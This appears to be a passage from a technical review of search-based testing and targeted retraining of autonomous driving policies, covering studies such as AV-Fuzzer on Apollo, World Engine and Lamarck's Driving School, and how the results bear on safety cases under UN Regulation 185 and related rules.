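Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, use this idea on four toy control tasks. They first search for failures, allowing 200 runs per search. In each failed run, they find the first state in which the policy's action breaks a safety rule. They then train a second, temporary policy from the states just before that point, with an extra penalty for breaking the rule. Finally, they use small PPO updates to move the original policy towards the temporary policy's actions in those states, leaving most of the original policy's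 other behaviour unchanged.

They compared this repair with two simpler ones. The table gives the number of failures that a search found in each policy.

| Task | Original policy | Trained on failures only | Trained from scratch on old and failing runs | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 174 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 102 | 0 | 89 (see below) |
| Bipedal Walker | 41 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
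| Lunar Lander | 41 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Training on the failures alone made the policy worse on two of the four tasks. It produced failures that the original policy didn't have, because the new policy's training included no ordinary situations. The targeted repair did best on Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander, and took between a quarter and a half as many training steps as training from scratch.

The Pendulum result is unclear. The paper reports in its text that the repaired policy had no failures on any task, but its table lists 89 on Pendulum. This may be a copying mistake, since another policy tested on Pendulum has the same figure. The paper also doesn't give rewards for ordinary runs before and after the repair. It measures how far the repaired policy's path through each task differs from the original's, but a policy could lose skill even if its path changes only slightly.

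*Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure, 2022) applies repeated retraining to adaptive cruise control on a straight road. Four numbers describe a scenario: the starting speed of each car, the gap between them and the front car's target speed. After each round of training, a search looks for scenarios with the lowest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed.

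The results of every search go into a library, which supplies half the scenarios for the next round. Newer searches get more weight. After three searches, the searches supply, from oldest to newest, 1/12, 1/6 and 1/4 of the training scenarios. Old failures stay in training, so the policy is less likely to forget how to handle them. Dagdanov and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions after several rounds.

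Their reward function also shows a limit of retraining. A crash subtracts 10 points, while a single step at top speed with a two-second gap earns about 7. Most of the real penalty for crashing is the reward the car would have earned in the rest of the episode, so the car loses very little by crashing near the end. More practice on failing scenarios won't fully fix a policy if its reward function barely penalizes some crashes, and engineers should check the reward function before blaming the training data.

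### Lamarck's Driving School

When adding failures to the training set, both the number and the timing matter. Adding too few leaves the policy's failures unfixed, and adding too many can damage its performance in ordinary conditions, as happened on Bipedal Walker. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the mix.

Each candidate has two parts. One is a list of 20 numbers that describes a mix of training scenarios, including traffic density, starting speeds, road curvature, tyre friction and how closely other cars approach. The other is a driving policy. One generation goes through these steps:

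1. For each of the ten candidates, a program picks training scenarios whose averages match the 20 numbers. It starts with a random set and swaps scenarios one at a time, keeping a swap if the match does not get worse. The pool holds 400 scenarios recorded by Waymo, plus 1,510 generated variations and 658 dangerous ones based on the same recordings.
2. Each candidate's policy trains on its own mix for 25,000 steps.
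3. Every policy drives the same 100 test scenarios, 50 from Waymo and 50 from another collection called nuScenes. The fitness rewards finishing and penalises collisions and leaving the road.
4. The three best candidates and one chosen at random become parents.
5. The next generation consists of four copies, three crossovers and three mutants. Crossover and mutation change only the 20 numbers. Each child takes over a parent's policy as it was after training.

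The last step is why the method is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who believed that animals pass on abilities they acquire during their lives. Here, the children inherit what their parents learned. This step also avoids the problem with averaging networks, since the genetic algorithm never changes the weights.

The search ran for 12 generations, which took 3 million training steps and 12,000 test runs. Ye and colleagues then turned the result into a fixed timetable by dividing the 12 generations into six stages and averaging the best mixes in each. They trained new policies on the six averaged mixes in order. This takes 300,000 steps, the same as an ordinary training run.

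Training begins in dense traffic with short gaps between cars, then moves to smooth, well-spaced traffic, fast and crowded roads, sparse traffic on awkward road layouts, and finally calm, well-spaced driving, so the stages do not simply go from easy to hard. The division into stages is partly a judgement, and the search ran only once, so another search might produce a different timetable.

| Training method | Overall score | Waymo collisions | nuScenes success | nuScenes collisions |
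|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 78.6 | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Easy to hard | 79.8 | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% |
| Dangerous scenarios throughout | 80.1 | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Evolved timetable | 82.7 | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% |
| Best policy from the search itself | 84.0 | 16.0% | 78.3% | 13.3% |

The first four rows are averages over five training runs, so the timetable's lead in overall score is fairly reliable. The timetable reduced collisions on the Waymo tests but made almost no difference on nuScenes. The last row is a single policy from a search that used ten times as many training steps.

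The evolved methods also had feedback that the other three lacked, because the search chose its mixes partly by their results on nuScenes scenarios. The final tests used different nuScenes scenarios, but a fairer comparison would still let each of the other methods tune its own mix on the same 100 scenarios the search used.

Selection noise affects this search too. A candidate's fitness rises by about one point when a single Waymo test scenario changes from a collision to a success. The timetable beat its closest rival by 2.6 points in the final tests, so a few chance successes during the search could easily have determined which mixes survived.

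Ye and colleagues tested each half of the method by removing it. Replacing the evolved mixes with random ones lowered the score from 84.0 to 71.8. Restarting every stage from the original policy lowered it to 67.9, but a drop was almost certain because no policy then trained for more than 25,000 steps. The random-mix result is more informative, though it comes from one run. It is also well below the 78.6 for plain recorded traffic, which suggests that a badly chosen mix can be worse than no mix.

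These policies still crash in more than one test in eight, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures. A team could target rare failures by adding known hard scenarios to the 100 test scenarios, while keeping enough ordinary ones to penalise mixes that make normal driving worse.

### Retraining a production system

*World Engine* (2026) is the largest test so far of retraining on rare cases, and it uses no genetic search. It begins with a camera-based policy trained to imitate human drivers. The policy plans a path through each recorded scene, and a simple simulator checks whether a car following that path would hit something or leave the road. The simulator flagged 5,340 of about 50,000 training scenes.

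The method then rebuilds each flagged scene as a 3D simulation that can produce realistic camera images from new viewpoints. A generative model varies what the other cars do, for example by making one cut in. The policy trains on these varied scenes by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The training data still includes ordinary recordings.

The test set contained 288 difficult four-second scenes that were not in the training data. A scene counts as completed if the car stays on the road and hits nothing. The planning score rates the paths the policy proposes in ordinary recorded scenes, but the policy does not drive those paths.

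| Extra training | Planning score, ordinary scenes | Rare scenes completed | Progress in rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Recorded ordinary scenes | 87.7 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recorded rare scenes | 88.5 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.6 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Rare scenes driven live in simulation | 88.5 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| The same, with varied traffic | 89.0 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

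More training on ordinary scenes did not improve driving in the rare ones, so longer training alone does not explain the gain in the last row. Training on recordings of rare scenes barely helped. To improve much, the policy had to drive through those scenes itself and learn from the consequences of its own actions.

The synthetic replays raised the completion rate almost as much as the full method, but they cut progress by nearly a third and lowered the planning score for ordinary scenes. The policy had apparently learned to avoid crashes largely by moving less, so the higher completion rate is misleading on its own. The full method also led to less progress than live driving in unvaried traffic, though slightly more than the original policy.

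The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, starting from a policy trained on 80,000 hours of driving. They retrained it on one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. In simulation, collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 cut-in tests and by 24.1% at intersections. In 10,986 common scenarios, collisions also fell, by 13.2% with moving objects and by 20% with stationary ones. The paper doesn't give the number of crashes behind these percentages, so it is hard to say how much of the smaller changes could be chance.

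The road test is far too short to show whether retraining made the policy safer. The retrained policy drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a safety intervention, while the original needed one. A policy that needs an intervention every 200 km on average still has a 37% chance of completing 200 km without any.

*World Engine* can find failures only in recorded situations, though a genetic search could supply others. Repeating the cycle of searching and retraining also tended to destabilise the smaller research policy, which has 58 million weights. The researchers suspect that it had too little capacity to absorb new corrections without disrupting what it had already learned. They don't know whether larger policies would be more stable.

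### How to judge a repair

A policy that passes the scenarios it was retrained on may have learned only those scenarios. Checking for this requires several different tests, and each should be run on both the old and new policies. The invented results below show why one test is not enough.

| Test | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures used in retraining | 100% fail | 3% fail |
| New variations on the same failure modes | 45% fail | 6% fail |
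| Failure modes left out of retraining | 45% fail | 43% fail |
| Fresh search, 1,000 runs | 40 failures, 8 modes | 35 failures, 7 modes |
| Ordinary traffic | 0.5% fail | 0.5% fail |
| Average speed in ordinary traffic | 24 m/s | 21 m/s |

This repair worked on the failure modes it targeted, including new examples of them. It did not help with the others, and it made the car slower everywhere, so the first row alone makes the policy look closer to fixed than it is.

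For the third test, the engineer has to set some failure modes aside before retraining. Each mode should stay entirely on one side of the split, because two failures from the same mode can be nearly identical, and separating them would make the test far too easy. Automatic grouping can also divide one kind of crash between two modes, so it helps to watch a few recordings from each side first.

Improvement on the failure modes left out of the repair is encouraging but not essential. Late braking and careless lane changes, for example, may have separate causes, and fixing one is worthwhile even if the other remains. If the failure rate on the left-out modes rises, however, the repair has probably fixed one weakness by making another worse.

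A fresh search of the repaired policy looks for weaknesses that nobody knew to test for, including ones the repair created. It needs the same budget and settings as the search of the old policy. A surrogate model or adversary trained against the old policy will keep steering the search towards weaknesses that may no longer exist, which makes the repair look better than it is. The engineer should retrain it on the repaired policy, or at least run part of the search from random scenarios. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta searched their repaired policies again, with another 200 runs each.

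Checking whether retraining has made the policy worse at ordinary driving takes the most runs. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 runs of each policy. Checks of speed, progress and harsh braking need far fewer, because every run gives a measurement, while few runs end in a crash. These measurements would also have revealed the overcautious policy in the *World Engine* experiments. Engineers can run these checks after every round of retraining and save the large crash comparison for a version they intend to keep.

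At least some of the tests should use a different simulator from the one used for the repair, especially if the repair used a learned world model like DreamTest's. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that such models are trained almost entirely on drives that ended without a collision, and that they fail systematically in dangerous situations. A model trained without any crashes may predict that the car will fit through a gap that is too small, and a policy trained inside that model would learn to drive into such gaps.

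Generated scenarios can also be unrealistic. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that steering a generator towards danger can produce physically or behaviourally implausible scenes, so improvement on them may not reduce the risk on real roads. Recorded near misses that were not used in the retraining are a useful check on both problems. There are usually too few to estimate a failure rate, but if the new policy does no better on them than the old one, the engineer has good reason to doubt the simulated gains.

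## Using the results to test real autonomous vehicles

Before a driverless car goes on sale, its manufacturer has to make a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Failures found by a search can be part of that evidence, alongside track tests and road miles.

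### Why road miles are not enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove themselves on the road alone. They treated every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. To show with confidence $C$ that a car completes at least a fraction $R$ of its miles without a failure, it must drive

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

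miles without any failure. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $R$ is $1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. At 95% confidence, $n$ is 275 million miles, the same answer as the $3/p$ rule for random testing. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

That figure assumes that nobody dies along the way. The table adds two harder goals and two more common kinds of event.

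| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet can therefore produce good evidence about crashes in a few months or years, but not about deaths. Fleet size is the easiest assumption to change. With 3,000 cars instead of 100, driving the 275 million miles would take about five months, but driving the 11 billion would still take 17 years.

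Other assumptions make the numbers too low. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The formula is also valid only if the car stays the same for the whole test. Li and colleagues report that Baidu, the Chinese company that develops the Apollo driving system, releases software updates every week. Miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

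### What a searched failure adds

A safety case consists of claims, such as "the car avoids every cut-in that a competent driver could avoid". One valid failure disproves such a claim. The manufacturer then has to repair the car or make a narrower claim, for example one that covers only lower speeds.

Engineers can also rerun the failing scenarios on every new version of the driving policy. They can recreate a few on a test track, where there is only time for a small number of runs.

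If a search finds no failures, the car may be safe or the search may be weak. A tester can measure the search's strength by running it with the same budget on an older version of the driving system that has known faults. If the search misses most of them, finding no failures in the new version is only weak evidence that it is safe. Whether or not the search finds failures, it doesn't give a failure rate, because estimating one requires tests sampled with known probabilities.

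### Genetic search on Apollo

Li and colleagues developed AV-Fuzzer, which uses a genetic search to test complete driving software. They ran Apollo 3.5 in LGSVL, a 3D simulator that produces camera and lidar data, so each test exercised everything from the sensors to the brakes. The genetic algorithm evolved the lane changes and target speeds of the surrounding cars on a freeway and a city road.

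Two additions help the search. When it finds a near miss, a second search tries close variations of that scenario for five generations, with twice the usual mutation rate. When the scores stop improving, the program generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from the ones least like those already tried. It judges similarity by comparing the cars' planned paths, so this step needs no simulator runs.

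Each run averaged 3.6 minutes, so the 20-hour budget allowed about 333 runs. In that time, AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning found five, and random testing found one. Li and colleagues report only one such comparison, so the exact ratios are uncertain. They sorted the 13 crashes into five types.

| What happened | Where Apollo went wrong |
|---|---|
| A car overtook closely, cut in and slowed down. | It did not anticipate the cut-in. |
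| Apollo planned one long curve around two slow cars. Both sped up, and it stayed between the lanes until it hit one. | It did not revise its plan. |
| A slow car drifted into Apollo's lane at 4.56 m/s. | It estimated the car's speed as zero. In a similar run, it predicted the path correctly but tried to overtake across it. |
| The car ahead hit a stationary car and stopped dead. | It began braking from 41 km/h with 7.3 m left and needed 8.75 m. |
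| Two cars drove side by side ahead. | It saw them as one car in the next lane. |

These descriptions are more useful to an engineer than a count of crashes, because each one points to a part of the software. Li and colleagues worked out the causes themselves and don't report that Baidu confirmed or repaired any of the faults.

They then ran the search for another 180 hours. It found 46 more crashes, all of the same five types, and they concluded that the search had reached saturation. That conclusion applies only to scenarios the genes could encode. The search varied the manoeuvres of other cars on two roads, so it could not have found a failure involving a pedestrian or heavy rain.

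The same experiment shows that finding no faults with a weak search is little evidence that none exist. In 200 hours, random testing found only one of the five types of fault, and the trained adversary found two. If engineers had fixed those two and repeated the adversary's search, it might have found nothing, even though the other three types remained.

### Pedestrians and changes in the weather

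Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested a later version, Apollo 6.0, with a pedestrian crossing the road. Their genetic algorithm varied the pedestrian's path and speed, the colours of objects, the weather and the time of day. With 200 runs of about ten seconds each, it caused twice as many collisions as random testing.

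Their score, which the search minimises, is

$$E = \text{distance to others} - \text{journey length} - 1000 \times \text{accidents},$$

where the first term adds up the distances at every time step. That sum can outweigh a crash. Suppose a run has 100 steps and ignore the length of the journey. A crash with the pedestrian at an average distance of 20 m scores $2{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 1{,}000$. A harmless run at an average distance of 9 m scores 900, so the search prefers it. Using the smallest distance in the run would avoid this problem.

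The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of all objects, so this search could not test whether Apollo detects pedestrians, despite the paper's title. Any failure had to come from a later stage, such as predicting the pedestrian's path or braking. Changes in colour and weather would have mattered much more if Apollo had needed to find objects in camera images.

A collision score also doesn't measure bad driving that happens to end safely. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoMEGA, a method that looks for such driving by comparing two versions of a scenario. It searches for a scenario $s$ and a change $q$ that together make the car break a rule about how $q$ should affect its driving. For example, if $s$ is a pedestrian crossing on a clear day and $q$ adds fog, the car should slow down. The score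 measures how far the car departs from that rule.

CoCoMEGA was tested on Interfuser, a driving system that uses neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. It found more severe and more varied violations than the methods it was compared with, and experts judged most of the violations to be real safety risks. This kind of test is particularly useful when people agree on how the car's behaviour should change but can't say exactly what the car should do.

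### Why learned starts are harder to use here

None of these three searches used a training log or a trained adversary to choose its first scenarios. The results for those two methods come from parking tasks, toy robots, and small policies on a two-lane highway. Some first scenarios written by language models, including SLaFE's, have been used to test Apollo.

One obstacle is the time needed to train an adversary. Dynasto used 3,000 training runs, which at AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per run would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days, on one machine. If the software under test were updated weekly, it would be out of date before the search began. Li and colleagues make a related argument for genetic search, which is that reinforcement learning requires many encounters with similar situations, and these rarely recur in a detailed simulator.

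Apollo also has no training log of the kind Indago uses. It combines separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, so there is no single record of a policy learning to drive by trial and error.

The nearest substitute for a training log is an archive of failures and near misses from earlier versions of the software. Engineers already have to keep these records for retesting, so using them to seed the search takes almost no extra work. The same precautions apply to both.

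### When simulators disagree

A failure in a simulator may not happen on the road. The simulated tyres may grip too little, or the network may make errors on simulated images that it would not make on real ones. Biagiola and colleagues cite an earlier study that ran the same pedestrian-detection tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found little agreement between the results.

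Their own experiment tested whether two imperfect simulators can predict failures better than one. They used BeamNG and Udacity, which model vehicle physics differently, and called the pair "digital siblings". The target was a digital twin, a software replica of one particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16 scale electric car. The experiment had four steps:

1. Search for difficult roads in each simulator separately with DeepHyperion, the grid-based method described earlier.
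2. Run the roads found in one simulator in the other as well.
3. Group the roads by their features, such as the number of bends, and calculate the share of failures in each group for each simulator.
4. Multiply the two shares to get a combined prediction, then run all the roads on the digital twin to check it.

They did this for three steering networks. Each had one version trained on plain simulator images and another on images altered to look like photographs. The table shows how well the predicted failures correlated with failures on the twin. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

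| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, though only narrowly for Chauffeur with photo-like images. On average it was only slightly better than BeamNG alone (0.55 against 0.54), while Udacity averaged 0.47. It mainly protects testers from picking the worse simulator, which they can't identify without a digital twin. Every correlation except Udacity's for Epoch was weaker with photo-like images, which are closer to what a real car's camera records.

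Combining simulators works best when their errors are in opposite directions. With photo-like images, the Dave-2 network's steering errors were smaller in BeamNG than in the twin, and larger in Udacity. The two simulators combined came closer to the twin than either did alone.

Multiplying the failure shares reduces false alarms, but it can hide real faults, which is a serious drawback for safety testing. If a simulator can't reproduce a failure, its failure share is zero, and so is the product. For example, if only one of two simulators models wet roads, a car that skids in every wet test in that simulator would still get a combined failure share of zero.

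A tester should keep failures from either simulator and use agreement between the two only to decide which failures to investigate first. Failures that occur in both can go straight to the test track. If a failure occurs in only one, an engineer should find out why the simulators differ before dismissing it.

The experiment did not include the physical car. Earlier work had found that the steering angles of three networks were distributed similarly on the real car and the twin, but that comparison did not cover failures. The tests also covered only lane keeping at up to 30 km/h without other traffic, so they don't show whether two simulators would produce the same result when a crash depends on how another driver reacts.

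### What operators use, and a crash to check against

Large companies can build digital twins of their own vehicles. Biagiola and colleagues name Waymo's Simulation City, Waabi World and Wayve's Infinity Simulator as examples, and report that such a simulator can take up to five years to build. Companies rarely share these simulators because they provide a competitive advantage, so outside researchers work mostly with general-purpose ones and can't easily check whether an operator's own simulator would show the same failures.

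Real crashes can be used to check the results without access to a company's simulator. The Pony.AI crash in Fremont, California, for example, resembles AV-Fuzzer's first type. A Tesla Model 3 overtook Pony.AI's test car and tried to merge into its lane. According to Li and colleagues, the test car didn't recognise what the Tesla was about to do and hit it from behind.

Before spending weeks running a search, a tester can recreate such a crash and check whether the search could have found it. RIGAA's genes describe only the road, so they can't represent the crash. Dynasto's genes can, but its cut-in rule would probably discard the crash, whereas AV-Fuzzer would count it as a failure. Repeating this with several reported crashes would show which kinds of accident a search can't find.

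### What the rules require in late 2026

The most important new rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle standards forum approved common safety requirements and a shared validation method for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is the main text for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale.

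As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is legally still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The agreement has 62 member countries, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, so at least 13 would have to object to block it. That seems unlikely, since more than half of them voted in June, all in favour.

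The regulation relies more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the parts that matter most for rare scenarios. The manufacturer must:

- describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, including critical situations and system faults;
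- explain how the chosen scenarios cover the operational design domain and its boundaries, with metrics and targets;
- use suitable techniques to explore the range of scenario parameters.

None of the quoted passages mentions genetic or other search-based testing. The last requirement clearly allows it, and a manufacturer could present a genetic search as one way to explore the parameters. But a search that concentrates on a few weaknesses will score badly on a coverage metric, so the manufacturer would also need something like a MAP-Elites grid or a separate set of evenly spread tests.

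The regulation also allows manufacturers to measure coverage both by the scenarios they test and by the driving abilities the vehicle demonstrates in them. This is close to the distinction between test coverage and policy competence. A manufacturer that reports only how many kinds of scenario it ran leaves out how well the car drove.

Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, makes some claims that go further than the text it quotes. For example, it states that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but one of the quoted passages requires assessors to consider the combined results of simulation, track tests and real-world driving. Road tests therefore still count as evidence, although miles alone are not enough.

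Assessors will also have to judge the simulators. A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. The proposal is for a parallel set of UN rules for countries outside the type-approval agreement. Such documentation for Ebadi and colleagues' pedestrian tests would have to include the fact that the simulator bypassed the cameras.

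A European Commission proposal from April covers the tests an assessor runs to check the manufacturer's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system's description and safety claims, and may run them in simulation if the toolchain is suitable. Failures from earlier searches are a good source of such tests, but the assessor should change the speeds and distances because the manufacturer may have tuned the car to the exact scenarios in its archive.

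The European Union's type-approval rules, Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers to document that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios. They also set out scenario parameters and criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport directorate DGITM, describes the aim as covering the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations. It stresses both scenario-generation methods and feedback from vehicles in use, which can reveal situations that the original tests missed.

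The United States is not part of the type-approval agreement, but it took part in the June vote on the parallel set of rules. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft to help decide the government's position and any domestic action. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as the standard of comparison. This standard is close to the idea of a valid failure, so a search with well-chosen validity rules would produce evidence directly relevant to British law.

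Two international standards are relevant to the same evidence. ISO 34502 provides the highway scenarios behind Dynasto's validity rules. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's abilities rather than by a malfunction. Yousefizadeh and colleagues designed CoCoMEGA with ISO 21448 in mind. Most of the Apollo failures also fit that standard's description, since the software was working as designed when it misjudged a cut-in or mistook two cars for one.

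### Questions for an assessor

An assessor reading a report on a genetic search needs enough detail to judge how strong the search was. The table lists the questions to ask and, as an example, the information Li and colleagues provide for AV-Fuzzer.

| Question | Answer for AV-Fuzzer |
|---|---|
| Which crashes counted as valid, and who checked them? | Crashes in which Apollo failed to keep a safe distance or give way. The researchers reviewed them all. |
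| How large was the budget, including training? | 20 hours, or about 333 runs, then another 180 hours. There was no training. |
| What did random testing find on the same budget? | One crash in the first 20 hours. |
| How many failures were new? | The search started from random scenarios, so it had no old failures to replay. |
| How many failure modes were there, and who grouped them? | Five, which the researchers grouped by cause. |
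| Which versions did the tester use? | Apollo 3.5 and the 2019.05 release of LGSVL. |
| Did the failures recur in another simulator or on a track? | The paper reports no such test. |
| What happened after repair? | The paper reports no repair. |

To check validity, the assessor should also ask for a sample of the crashes the rules rejected. If a competent driver could have avoided several of them, the rules are too strict and the report understates the problem. The assessor can then apply different rules to the archive without running the search again.

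The budget should cover every search the manufacturer ran, including those that found nothing or stopped early. Chance can affect the result of a single search, so the report should give the results of several repeats. It should also state how many failures the same method found in an older version with known faults.

If the search began with recorded failures, the report should count them separately from new ones. It should also explain how the tester grouped failures into modes and whether a different grouping would change the count much.

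The policy version has to identify the exact software and network weights, because even a small update can change which scenarios fail. If the version going on sale is newer than the one tested, the manufacturer should at least rerun the archived scenarios on it and do a shorter new search.

After a repair, the assessor should ask for all the before-and-after tests described earlier, including a new search for failures and a comparison of ordinary driving, not just a rerun of the old failures.
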